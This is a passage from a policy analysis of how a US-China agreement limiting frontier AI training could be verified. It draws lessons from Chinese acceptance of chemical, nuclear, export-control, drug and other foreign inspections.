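Access to American chips is the most obvious leverage to use in place of access to American stock markets. Congress could allow exports of Nvidia's H200 or its successors only to data centers that admit inspectors. Commercial operators that wanted the chips would then have a reason to press Beijing to allow inspections, as the US-listed companies did with audits.

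Chips would give Washington less lasting leverage, however. A listing can end at any time, but a chip keeps working after delivery, so a threat to cut off supply would mainly affect future sales. The threat would weaken further as Huawei's chips improved, and it would not affect sites that used only Chinese chips. Unless the two governments negotiated the condition, China could also block it with an order like the one in the Nuctech case.

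Reciprocity could be a stronger incentive for AI inspections. The CSRC emphasized that the audit agreement gave both countries equal rights, but this was largely symbolic because few American companies list in China. Chinese inspectors would have much more to inspect in American AI data centers. If Beijing worried that American companies were secretly exceeding a shared limit, it would have its own reason to want inspections, and Washington could make Chinese access to data centers in Tennessee depend on American access to those in Inner Mongolia.

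Negotiators could also copy the act's procedure. The PCAOB had published its tests for complete access, and the act had already fixed the consequence of failing them. An AI inspectorate could likewise report regularly on whether it had been able to choose sites, read full logs and question staff. If it reported that one country had blocked it, the other could suspend its own obligations without first proving that a forbidden training run had taken place. A country that refused access would then risk losing the other's compliance, even if it had nothing to hide.

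For AI inspections, the waiting period before penalties would have to be far shorter than the two or three years Congress allowed for audits. An audit firm's papers from 2021 were still useful in 2022, and the delay gave companies time to lobby their government. A developer that blocked inspectors for even one month could finish a large training run and copy the weights to another site before anyone imposed a penalty.

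## What have nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors been allowed to see in China?

China let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants 25 years before it let foreign inspectors see its auditors' papers. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. By March 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created to check compliance, had carried out 710 inspections in China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Beijing had a commercial reason to accept inspections, since the treaty restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. Nuclear inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), have seen far less of China.

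### Declared factories and an army laboratory

The convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 mostly covers their key ingredients. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that could serve as weapons or ingredients but that industry also uses in bulk. Each government declares the sites that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, along with larger plants that make other organic chemicals, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. In 2023 China declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to be inspected. They made up about 28 percent of the world total, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023).

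Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The table gives the treaty's time limits and the number of visits to China in 2016, from *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of China's official report for that year.

| Kind of plant | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length | Inspections in China, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
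| Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours | 8 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 7 |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 13 |

The treaty allows at most 20 visits a year to the last two kinds of plant in any one country, and in 2016 the OPCW used all 20 in China. At that year's rate of 28 industrial inspections, it would need about fifty years to visit all 1,390 sites once. Such infrequent inspections might be enough for the many modest clusters that an AI agreement would cover, but they would not be enough for the largest data centers, where inspectors would need to catch every forbidden training run.

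By the end of 2024, China had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). At least three-quarters of the other 193 concerned chemical weapons that Japan left behind after the Second World War. In March 2026, China's ambassador said the industrial total had passed 540, with "zero outstanding issue recorded" (Shen, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check that claim, because the OPCW keeps its reports on individual inspections confidential.

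A few visits have involved the military. The convention lets each country keep one small facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. China's belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the army's Academy of Military Sciences. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019. China also received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, at a site the foreign ministry did not name.

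Foreign officials have therefore lawfully entered a Chinese military research institute. But China had itself declared the facility and knew what the visitors would look for. Their interest in one small laboratory also gave them no right to tour the rest of the institute.

### The duty to admit inspectors

China had already hosted more than 467 inspections when its industry ministry first added companies' inspection duties to its detailed rules on controlled chemicals in 2018. In a note on the draft rules, the ministry said that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was shifting its focus from destroying stockpiles to monitoring industry, and that this would affect China most because it had the most sites to inspect.

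Under the ministry's 2018 rules, a company whose chemicals reach the treaty's thresholds must accept international inspection. It must supply the data inspectors need, answer their questions promptly, let them see the areas covered by their mandate and help them take samples. It must also give them a workspace and a means of communication. Local officials handle transport and safety. A company that refuses or obstructs an inspection faces a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,400).

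The rules require officials who handle companies' declarations to protect commercial and technical secrets, but they contain no clause on state secrets and do not exempt inspections from the secrecy laws. A manager who found a possible state secret in a production record would presumably have to use the ordinary referral procedure. This has apparently caused little trouble at chemical plants, where officials know years ahead which sites inspectors may choose and can settle such questions before an inspection.

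An AI agreement could use the same kind of rule, with a threshold measured in chips instead of tonnes, but it would need a larger penalty and an explicit exemption. If an AI company faced a fine of 30,000 yuan for refusing an inspector and a possible fine of 5 million yuan for giving her data without approval, its lawyers would probably advise it to refuse.

The ministry that issued these rules also licenses most Chinese data centers, so it would be a natural host for AI inspectors. It runs the national office for the chemical treaty, while a joint meeting of 17 government bodies decides larger questions. Local officials prepare companies for visits. In August 2016 the national office rehearsed an international inspection at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi, according to 国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* (2025). Chongqing's industry commission included readiness for OPCW inspectors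 in its 2025 spot checks of chemical companies (重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于印发2025年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案的通知* (2025)). Rehearsals make engineers less likely to panic or reveal a secret by accident, but they could also help a dishonest company practice a false account.

China has accommodated inspectors in some respects. During the pandemic it opened five temporary points of entry and admitted inspectors during public holidays. But it has also tried to limit their discretion. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) asked for less "arbitrary discretion" in judging the results of inspections and for no extra burden on companies. It also asked for fewer repeat visits to plants that make certain flame retardants. These plants account for 60 to 70 percent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. In negotiations over AI inspections, Beijing is likely to ask for fixed checklists and narrow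 definitions, which would protect inspectors from accusations of prying but make it harder for them to follow up on anything odd.

China has also argued that riskier sites should be inspected more. A 2008 *Position Paper* on verification ranked ordinary organic chemical plants as the lowest risk, which suited China because it had the most of them. In AI, the same principle would send more inspectors to the United States, which has the largest data centers.

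### Weapons that Japan left behind

Japanese troops buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. Searchers have found them at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and other provincial-level regions. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them, and the two countries agreed to do this in China. They had destroyed 65,903 items by the end of March 2023. However, Japan has missed four deadlines, and the current plan expires in 2027.

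The OPCW had carried out 146 inspections of this work by April 2023, almost a quarter of all its inspections in China up to then. China welcomes these visits, and Shen called for stronger monitoring and verification to make sure that Japan meets its obligations. Beijing takes a different tone about its own factories because an adverse finding in this work would embarrass Tokyo. China might likewise be more willing to discuss AI inspections if they began with something it wanted to know about American laboratories.

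In October 2022, when pandemic rules made travel difficult, China hosted an online inspection of the chemical weapons Japan had abandoned there. On-site inspections resumed the following April. China has accepted a remote visit as an official inspection, although viewing shells through a camera is much easier than checking a compute log, and both governments wanted inspectors to see the work.

### Inspections on suspicion

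The inspections described so far cover declared sites and abandoned weapons. A member that suspects cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

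China therefore has no veto over a challenge inspection on its territory. To block one, it would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection overnight. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would be weaker on this point, since it would apparently let China block an inspection alone.

No country appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether China would honor its commitment to accept one. The United States has not requested one, although State Department compliance reports have for several years raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins and drug-based agents. A search that found nothing would have been embarrassing, and China could have responded with a request of its own.

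Chinese diplomats pressed for stronger protection against abuse of inspections while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Beijing raised the issue again in declarations in 1993 and 1997. China had more success in the 1996 talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. It wanted two-thirds of that treaty's council to approve each on-site inspection, and settled with Washington for 30 votes out of 51. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The test ban treaty has never come into force, so no inspector has used its procedure.

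Since then Beijing has held much the same position on challenge inspections. China's *Position Paper* (2003) called them important for deterring violations, but said anyone who abused the right should "bear the political, legal and economic consequences". It also said governments should first clear up suspicions through dialogue, without harming state security or confidentiality. China's *Position Paper* (2008) on challenge inspection went further and called abuse itself a violation of the convention. It listed three matters that members still had to settle: the form of the notice, the inspectors' equipment and the punishment for abuse.

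The treaty already encourages governments to consult before requesting an inspection, without limiting their right to request one. After an abusive request, the council considers a mild penalty, which is making the accuser pay some of the cost. China has never set out precisely what it would count as abuse. A government might honestly misread a satellite photograph, and would hesitate to request an inspection if it risked punishment for such a mistake. In an AI agreement, limiting how many requests each side can make per year would discourage harassment without anyone having to prove bad faith.

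China also objects when an inspecting body takes on new tasks. It voted against the OPCW's budget for five consecutive years from 2018 because the budget funded investigators to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China maintains that the convention does not give the organization this role. An AI inspectorate would be wise to have every task it might need to do written into the agreement from the start, including testing new kinds of model and inspecting new kinds of chip.

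### What a host may cover up

Governments accepted challenge inspections partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host manage what the team sees. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules from Part X of the Verification Annex. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must begin recording every vehicle leaving the suspected site. It must let the team into the requested area within 108 hours of arrival, and the inspection can then last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

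Inside the site, the two sides negotiate how much the team can see in each place. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- have inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings at random
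- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

The host must still allow the greatest degree of access it can. It may take the measures necessary to protect national security, but may not use them to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a locked room from the doorway.

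This works for chemicals because the inspectors' question is narrow. A test can show whether a tank contains traces of a nerve agent without revealing how the company makes its pesticides. Many AI questions are harder to answer without exposing other secrets. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at them. If the host logged off the computers, as the chemical rules allow, AI inspectors couldn't check what the chips were doing. An AI agreement would have to require the computers to stay logged on and specify which fields on the screen the host could hide.

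Choosing buildings at random would be easier to apply to AI inspections. Suppose a site has 40 computer halls and the host lets inspectors pick ten at random. If a forbidden training run occupies four halls, the inspectors have about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of them. They would still need the hall's compute log, or some other measurement, to recognize the run. The host could move the work elsewhere before the inspection, so inspectors would want a record of which halls were busy before the host received notice.

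The timetable for chemical inspections is also too slow for computer files. In the five days between notice and access, a host could delete a log or send a model's weights to another city, and monitoring the gate would not detect it. Hardware is harder to remove unnoticed, because ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard eight-chip servers weighing about 160 tonnes, and the record of departing vehicles would probably reveal an attempt to move them. A challenge inspection on the chemical model could therefore check a chip inventory fairly well, but it could check a compute log only if the operator had already stored a copy or digital fingerprint of it somewhere outside its control.

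The Chinese industry ministry's 2018 rules also don't clearly require every site to admit international inspectors. They define international inspections as including "initial and routine" ones, with an "etc." that might cover challenge inspections, but only companies above the chemical thresholds have a duty to cooperate. The owner of an undeclared warehouse that made no scheduled chemicals would have no clear duty under these rules to let inspectors in.

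### The nuclear sites China put on a list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, requires most countries to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. These safeguards use accounting, cameras, seals and inspections to check that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. The treaty does not require them for the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including China and the United States, but all five have volunteered some civilian sites.

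China was the last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to offer civilian nuclear sites for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1985 it surprised an IAEA conference by offering to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations", but did not name any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. It then signed a safeguards agreement with the agency, the *Agreement of 20 September 1988*, which took effect a year later.

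China gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. It has chosen only a few, partly because it has little reason to spend money monitoring civilian plants in a country that may lawfully make nuclear weapons. Those chosen have included a small experimental reactor near Beijing and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi, built with Russian centrifuges. The enrichment plant is more relevant to AI because centrifuges are secret and valuable, and the same technology can make material for weapons. China let foreign inspectors check what went into and came out of the plant, but China itself had chosen to put the plant on the list.

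China signed an additional protocol with the IAEA in December 1998, and it took effect in March 2002. In countries without nuclear weapons, such protocols give the IAEA much more information and let inspectors look for undeclared activity. China's protocol is far narrower and mainly requires it to report on nuclear trade and cooperation with those countries, which helps the agency detect secret programs there. It gives inspectors no general right to search China for hidden nuclear work.

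These arrangements exclude everything military. The IAEA has no right to inspect China's warheads, the factories that make them, its stocks of weapons material or its naval reactors, and China has never let foreign inspectors count the weapons it considers essential to its security. The foreign ministry's *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) describes effective verification as useful for the credibility of disarmament treaties, but no treaty in force limits China's warheads, so inspectors have no limit to verify.

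### American exclusions

The United States has similar protections. Its offer to open nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, in force since 1980, excludes facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance, and Washington decides which those are. Its additional protocol, in force since 2009, is much broader than China's and does provide for access to other locations, but has the same national security exclusion. As in China, the IAEA has chosen few American sites to inspect.

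For chemical inspections, American law is more openly restrictive than any published Chinese rule. The 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception and does not allow reservations to its articles. Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. No president appears to have used the power to refuse, and American companies receive routine inspections much as Chinese ones do.

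Beijing could ask for the same power to refuse inspections in an AI agreement, and American negotiators would struggle to call the request unreasonable. Either government could then block the most important inspection. It would be better for both to give up the power to refuse outright and rely on managed access.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts and escorts OPCW teams in the United States, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. BIS also runs the export controls on AI chips. If it received Chinese AI inspectors, or processed what American inspectors brought home, Chinese officials would have even more reason to fear that chip counts would be used as export-control evidence.

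### When the secret and the commercial share a building

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections both depend on being able to separate one site from another, such as a fertilizer plant from an army laboratory. China can list an enrichment plant for inspection and leave a warhead factory off the list without affecting what inspectors see at the enrichment plant. An AI data center, by contrast, may serve a ministry, a bank and a game company at once, and its operator can move their jobs between halls within minutes. Excluding every building that did some sensitive work might rule out most of the large cloud sites. If the authorities excluded only the sensitive jobs, inspectors would need a way to know how much computing those jobs used.

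A voluntary list of sites would be a particularly bad model for an AI limit. It does little harm in the nuclear case, because China is allowed to have nuclear weapons and a hidden weapons site does not break the treaty. But a limit on AI training would bind both the army and companies. If China could choose which data centers to declare, it could comply at all of them and train a forbidden model at another.

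The chemical model fits better, because it combines declarations with routine visits and a right to inspect other sites when a violation is suspected. A proposal in War on the Rocks is similar for AI. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare narrow extracts with chip inventories. It would ask for managed access only if the evidence suggested a violation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much more intrusive inspections, with American and Chinese inspectors stationed inside AI companies and able to read staff messages and work logs. China has not accepted anything close to this from chemical or nuclear inspectors.

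*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, also draws on past cooperation between the two countries. It starts by turning broad aims into specific, checkable claims. The record of chemical inspectors in China supports this approach, since they have gained access to hundreds of factories with a short list of questions. An AI inspector with a general brief to find out what a laboratory was doing would instead alarm both the company and the Ministry of State Security.

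China has thus already accepted, for chemicals, most of what routine AI inspections of purely commercial sites would require. Its record is a much weaker precedent for inspections of shared or military sites, because the OPCW has made more than 700 visits without having to ask a Chinese operator to identify the army among its customers.

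## What happened when China admitted foreign officials under narrower agreements?

China has also admitted foreign officials under agreements much narrower than the weapons treaties. Since the late 1980s, Americans have checked exported machines at Chinese companies, visited prisons, guarded satellites on a Chinese army base and inspected drug factories. A World Health Organization (WHO) team went to Wuhan in 2021 to study how the Covid-19 pandemic began. In an older arrangement, Chinese technicians ran American listening equipment near the Soviet border, and both governments used the results. Most of these arrangements rested on a memorandum or an informal understanding rather than a treaty, and an early AI agreement might too.

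### Checks on exported American technology

American officials make end-use checks to find out whether a controlled machine is still with the Chinese company that bought it. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes these checks as on-site visits to confirm that the buyer is reliable and is complying with any export license. BIS, the American export-control bureau, keeps officers at the embassy in Beijing to do this work. Counting licensed AI chips in a data center would be much the same.

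The checks in China began after President Bill Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998, and the Commerce Department announced the hundredth about two years later. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported in *Export Controls* (2004) that Hong Kong and Russia did not ask for notice of visits, while China made American officials follow a set of protocols and, by the officials' account, limited the number of checks each year.

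In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on an "end-use visit understanding". *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official American summary of that month's trade talks, says the understanding set procedures for visits and a way to discuss problems, and should allow more high-technology exports to China. The text of the understanding does not appear to be public. China's Ministry of Commerce schedules the visits, and its officials normally attend.

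The visitors are supposed to see the goods, or at least records of what happened to them, but they have often failed to do either. GAO reviewed 428 checks that American officials made in China and seven other countries between 2000 and 2002. In 104 of them, the officials went to the importer instead of the company using the goods, and they passed 62 without seeing the item. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics. To address this, Commerce gave a team of engineers a day's instruction on chipmaking tools in February 2003 and then sent them to China, where they confirmed that a company was obeying its license.

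Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, doubted that American visitors could be sure none of the books they saw were "doctored" (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). An AI inspector would have the same worry about compute logs.

The system broke down when the Chinese government stopped scheduling visits. By autumn 2022 it had not allowed a check for more than two years, partly because of the pandemic. On October 7 BIS published a new rule and a policy with two deadlines, which the law firm Akin Gump summarized. If nobody could check a company within 60 days of a request, BIS would put it on the Unverified List, which makes American exports to it more cumbersome. If the Chinese government kept obstructing the check for another 60 days, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology almost completely.

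The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organizations to that list, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Within weeks, Chinese companies were asking American officials for checks, as Pan reported in the South China Morning Post. In December, the bureau removed 27 parties from the list after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

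BIS credits the policy for the change. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes an official who counted more than 130 completed checks in the policy's first year. But The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that another official said the improvement began when China's lockdowns ended. Visits would have increased somewhat even without the policy.

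The timing suggests that the policy, rather than the easing of pandemic controls, explains the improvement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) quotes Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, describing "better behavior" on December 6, 2022. The 60-day deadline for companies already on the Unverified List ran out that day, and China lifted most of its pandemic controls only afterward. Estevez warned that he had seen such changes of attitude before and did not know how long this one would last.

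The increase in checks lasted at least two years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists 62 post-shipment checks for fiscal year 2022, 238 for 2023 and 174 for 2024. These figures combine the mainland with Hong Kong, which probably explains why they include 84 checks in fiscal 2021, when the mainland was allowing none. Even the 2023 checks covered only about one export shipment in 8,000.

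The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was responsible for some of the remaining failures. Of the 642 checks recorded for 2020 to 2024, it had never carried out 23 and had left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. It had also failed to add the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list until the auditors noticed. The threat of listing works only if BIS keeps track of the results. BIS still uses the list, and added five more parties in China in April 2025, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025).

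The 2004 understanding covers controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, so it should cover Nvidia chips that China buys under license. American officials may therefore already have a lawful way to count some AI chips in Chinese data centers, although there seems to be no public report of such a count. They could not use the understanding to count Huawei's chips, and they would have grounds to ask about a compute log only if a license condition mentioned computing jobs.

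### Visits to prisons that exported goods

American law has banned imports made with prison labor since the 1930s, but customs officers cannot tell who made a product by looking at it. In August 1992, the United States and China signed a memorandum to deal with this. Its terms, which Bader listed for the State Department in *DAS Bader on U.S.-China Prison Labor Agreements*, included prompt investigations, exchanges of evidence and "the prompt facilitation of visits" to suspected sites whenever either side asked.

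USINFO's *Treasury Official on U.S.-China Prison Labor Agreements* records that Chinese officials answered slowly and gave little detail. In response, the two sides signed a Statement of Cooperation with clearer rules in March 1994. China would arrange a visit within 60 days of a written request, but the request had to rest on specific information, only officials from the American diplomatic mission could go, and the visit had to conform to Chinese laws and regulations. If an AI agreement contained that last condition, all of China's secrecy and data rules would apply to inspections.

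American officials got into some prisons. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the Commerce Department, under pressure from Congress, asked to see five, and that embassy staff visited a diesel factory after a delay. A 60-day wait gives a prison time to change what its workshop is making, so a visit that found nothing wrong proved little about the goods already shipped.

China also disputed which places the agreements covered. It said that its "re-education through labor" camps, where the police could send people without trial, were not prisons, and it kept American officials out of them. If an AI agreement gave inspectors access to "data centers", China could similarly say that a university laboratory or an army command post full of AI chips was not one. That would be harder if the agreement defined the sites it covered by their number of chips.

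Cooperation seems to have followed American pressure. In 1993 Clinton made compliance with the prison-labor memorandum a condition for renewing China's normal trade terms the next year. The two governments signed the 1994 statement about ten weeks before he had to decide, and he then renewed the terms and dropped the human rights conditions. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (1995) found that China had not shown enough willingness to meet its responsibilities, though customs officials had recently noticed more cooperation. The improvement did not last. A witness told the U.S. Senate in 1997 that the agreements "are not working", and at a 2008 hearing, whose record the USC U.S.-China Institute holds, a commissioner said American officials often found their counterparts unresponsive or obstructive.

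The United States could still stop suspect goods at the border, but it needed evidence, which the visits were supposed to supply. A prison that kept visitors out might therefore be better off than one that let them in. Counting a refusal against the host, as the European Commission does when companies withhold records, would remove that advantage.

### American guards at Chinese launch sites

In the late 1980s China began offering cheap launches for foreign satellites. Many of the satellites were American, and Washington did not want Chinese engineers to examine them. It signed an agreement with Beijing in 1988, before approving the first launches, and another in 1993. China gave the Americans complete control of each satellite while it was in the country. No Chinese national could go near it without an escort, and the satellite company could give the Chinese only the information they needed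 to attach it to the rocket.

The launch center at Xichang was on a Chinese army base. One or two monitors from the US Defense Department watched over the work there for the five to eight weeks before a launch and sat in on technical meetings. The American company had to keep its part of the buildings secure, usually with about a dozen private guards. This is an odd precedent for an inspection, because the Americans had come to protect their own secrets.

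A dispute in September 1992 showed the limits of the American monitors' authority. Chinese technicians were working on guidance equipment near the top of a rocket, within reach of the Swedish satellite just above. When the American monitor tried to watch, the site commander stopped him. The Chinese side argued that the technicians were working on their own equipment, that this required no notice, and that the Americans could trust them not to touch the satellite. Data center operators could make a similar argument about a hall next to the one an inspector had come to see.

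But most of the recorded lapses were on the American side. Staff left doors unsealed and documents lying about, and guards slept on duty. One laptop with pictures of a satellite was found unattended in a hotel room. As many as five monitors rotated through a single launch, so the newest often did not know what the previous one had allowed the engineers to discuss. After a rocket crashed in 1996, the only monitor on site could not stop company managers from going to the wreckage without him.

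The United States also relaxed its own rules. GAO (1999) counted 43 launch campaigns by China, Russia and Ukraine and found that eight of the licenses had not required monitors or a plan for protecting the technology. CBS News published findings that several launches in the 1990s went ahead unmonitored. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department in 1999. American manufacturers later paid $65 million in settlements over their dealings with Chinese rocket makers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

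No witness confirmed that China had obtained secret technology through lax security at a launch site, but this is weak reassurance because China could have learned a good deal in two hours alone with a satellite and left no trace. China generally continued to give the monitors access because it wanted the launch fees and would have received no more satellites to launch if it had expelled them.

### Listening stations with Chinese operators

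The 1979 Iranian revolution deprived the United States of the listening posts it had used to track Soviet missile tests. It needed a replacement quickly, partly to check whether Moscow was complying with arms-control limits. Western China was close to the test ranges. In April of that year, Deng Xiaoping told visiting American senators that China could accept American equipment on its territory if Chinese staff ran it and both countries received the information.

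The two governments set up stations at Qitai and Korla in Xinjiang on roughly those terms. The CIA supplied the equipment and trained the operators, and American technicians visited occasionally for maintenance and advice. China controlled the sites and decided who could enter. Washington received recordings of the signals that Soviet missiles sent back during flight, and did not need Americans on site to get them. Analysts could work out much about the missiles' performance from these recordings.

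Surprisingly little seems to have gone wrong. The stations reportedly kept running after American news organizations revealed them in 1981, and even after the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, when Washington suspended other military cooperation. Much of the record is still secret, so this account depends heavily on former officials and journalists, who may not have known about every dispute.

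Under a similar arrangement for AI, foreign instruments could measure power or network traffic at a Chinese site while Chinese staff looked after them, so no inspector would have to live there. But in Xinjiang both countries were watching the Soviet Union, so China wanted the signals to be right and had no motive to falsify them. An operator looking after an instrument that measured its own data center might have a very strong motive to falsify its readings.

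### Drug inspectors from the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for American patients, including those abroad. A 2007 agreement with China's drug regulator gave the two agencies a framework for cooperation, and the FDA opened an office in Beijing the next year, but China held back visas for additional inspectors. The White House announced a deal on the visas in December 2013, and ECA Academy's *FDA plans significant increase of GMP Inspections in China* then described the problem as solved. Eleven months later, Yang (2014) reported in *FDA close to getting visa for inspectors in China* that the visas had still not come through.

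FDA inspectors need the Chinese government's permission to enter the country and the company's permission to enter the factory. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* points out that American law gives the FDA no power to demand entry abroad. Foreign plants may get up to 12 weeks' notice, and a GAO official told Congress that this made inspectors less likely to see normal working conditions, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Chinese regulators may attend inspections as observers.

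Inspectors can usually see production lines, laboratories and batch records, which contain many trade secrets but rarely anything of military interest. But RAPS (2024) reported that one Chinese drugmaker kept inspectors out of its manufacturing rooms and would not let them photograph filling machines they considered dirty. The FDA put the company's products on an import alert, which allows officials to hold them at the American border.

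According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the pandemic cut inspections in China to 15 percent of their 2019 level in 2020, and they had recovered to only 29 percent by 2023, compared with 62 percent for foreign countries as a whole. The same article reports 150 refused inspections between 2021 and early 2024, with a peak of 62 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, though it is not clear that all of these happened in China. Visas also became a problem again, and GAO found in 2024 that China's withholding of them had contributed to the backlog.

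In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, building on trials in India and China, and threatened action against any firm that refused entry. It is unclear how many surprise visits it has since made in China. An inspector who needs a new visa alerts the Chinese government to the trip, even if the factory doesn't know about it, so this approach depends on staff who already live in China or hold multiple-entry visas. The agency is also finding ways to check drugs without traveling, and by November 2026 it was taking samples from pharmacies and distributors, according to a headline from ECA Academy.

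The fear of arrest that kept some German drug inspectors at home seems to have troubled the Americans less than visas and locked doors.

### The WHO mission to Wuhan

In May 2020 the WHO's member states, including China, asked the organization to help find the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. Under terms the WHO and China agreed on that July, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and an international team would review the results with them and plan further work. The terms gave the team no right to search premises or seize records.

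Seventeen international experts worked with 17 Chinese counterparts from mid-January to February 10, 2021. China had delayed the trip by not completing the entry permissions on time. The visitors spent their first two weeks in quarantine, holding meetings by video, which left less than two weeks for site visits. They visited hospitals, the market linked to many early cases and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Chinese officials arranged the program and accompanied them.

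The main dispute was over patient records. The team had asked for the raw data on 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said afterward that the team received only a summary, which made it hard to look for connections that the Chinese scientists might have missed. Another member, Peter Daszak, said the team had received important new information throughout. When the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, published the report in March, he also said that the experts had described difficulties in getting raw data.

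Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that the foreign experts had been able to see the data in Wuhan but that Chinese law did not allow them to photograph some of it or take it away. If so, the law restricted copying rather than viewing, but reading data briefly on someone else's screen is a poor way to test it. An AI inspector would have the same problem if she could look at a compute log but not run her own calculations on it.

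China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase in July 2021, partly because it included audits of laboratories. The WHO could not penalize it for this. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group was still waiting for genetic sequences from early patients and for information on safety at the Wuhan laboratories. The group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident.

### What the cases have in common

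| Case | What China stood to gain | Notice | Chinese presence | Cost of refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | American technology | Yes | Normally | Small until 2022, then possible loss of American supplies | No mainland checks for over two years, then more than 130 in one |
| Prison visits | Normal trade terms, until 1994 | Up to 60 days | Yes | Serious until 1994, small afterward | Some visits, then long obstruction |
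| Satellite monitors | Launch fees | Monitors stayed throughout | Yes, on an army base | Loss of the launches | Steady access, with many American lapses |
| Xinjiang stations | Data on Soviet missiles | Not needed | Chinese staff ran them | Loss of equipment and training | Shared data for about a decade or more |
| FDA inspections | Drug sales in America | Usually, up to 12 weeks | Sometimes | Exclusion of a company's drugs | Regular visits, with visa delays and refusals |
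| WHO mission | Some influence over the findings | Months | Yes | No formal penalty | Summaries in place of raw data, and no second phase |

Access worked best where China got something valuable in return, as it did with the satellites and the listening stations. It worked worst in the prisons after 1994 and in Wuhan, where an honest visit could bring China mostly embarrassment. This pattern has the broadest support, though there are only six cases and the drug inspections fit it only loosely.

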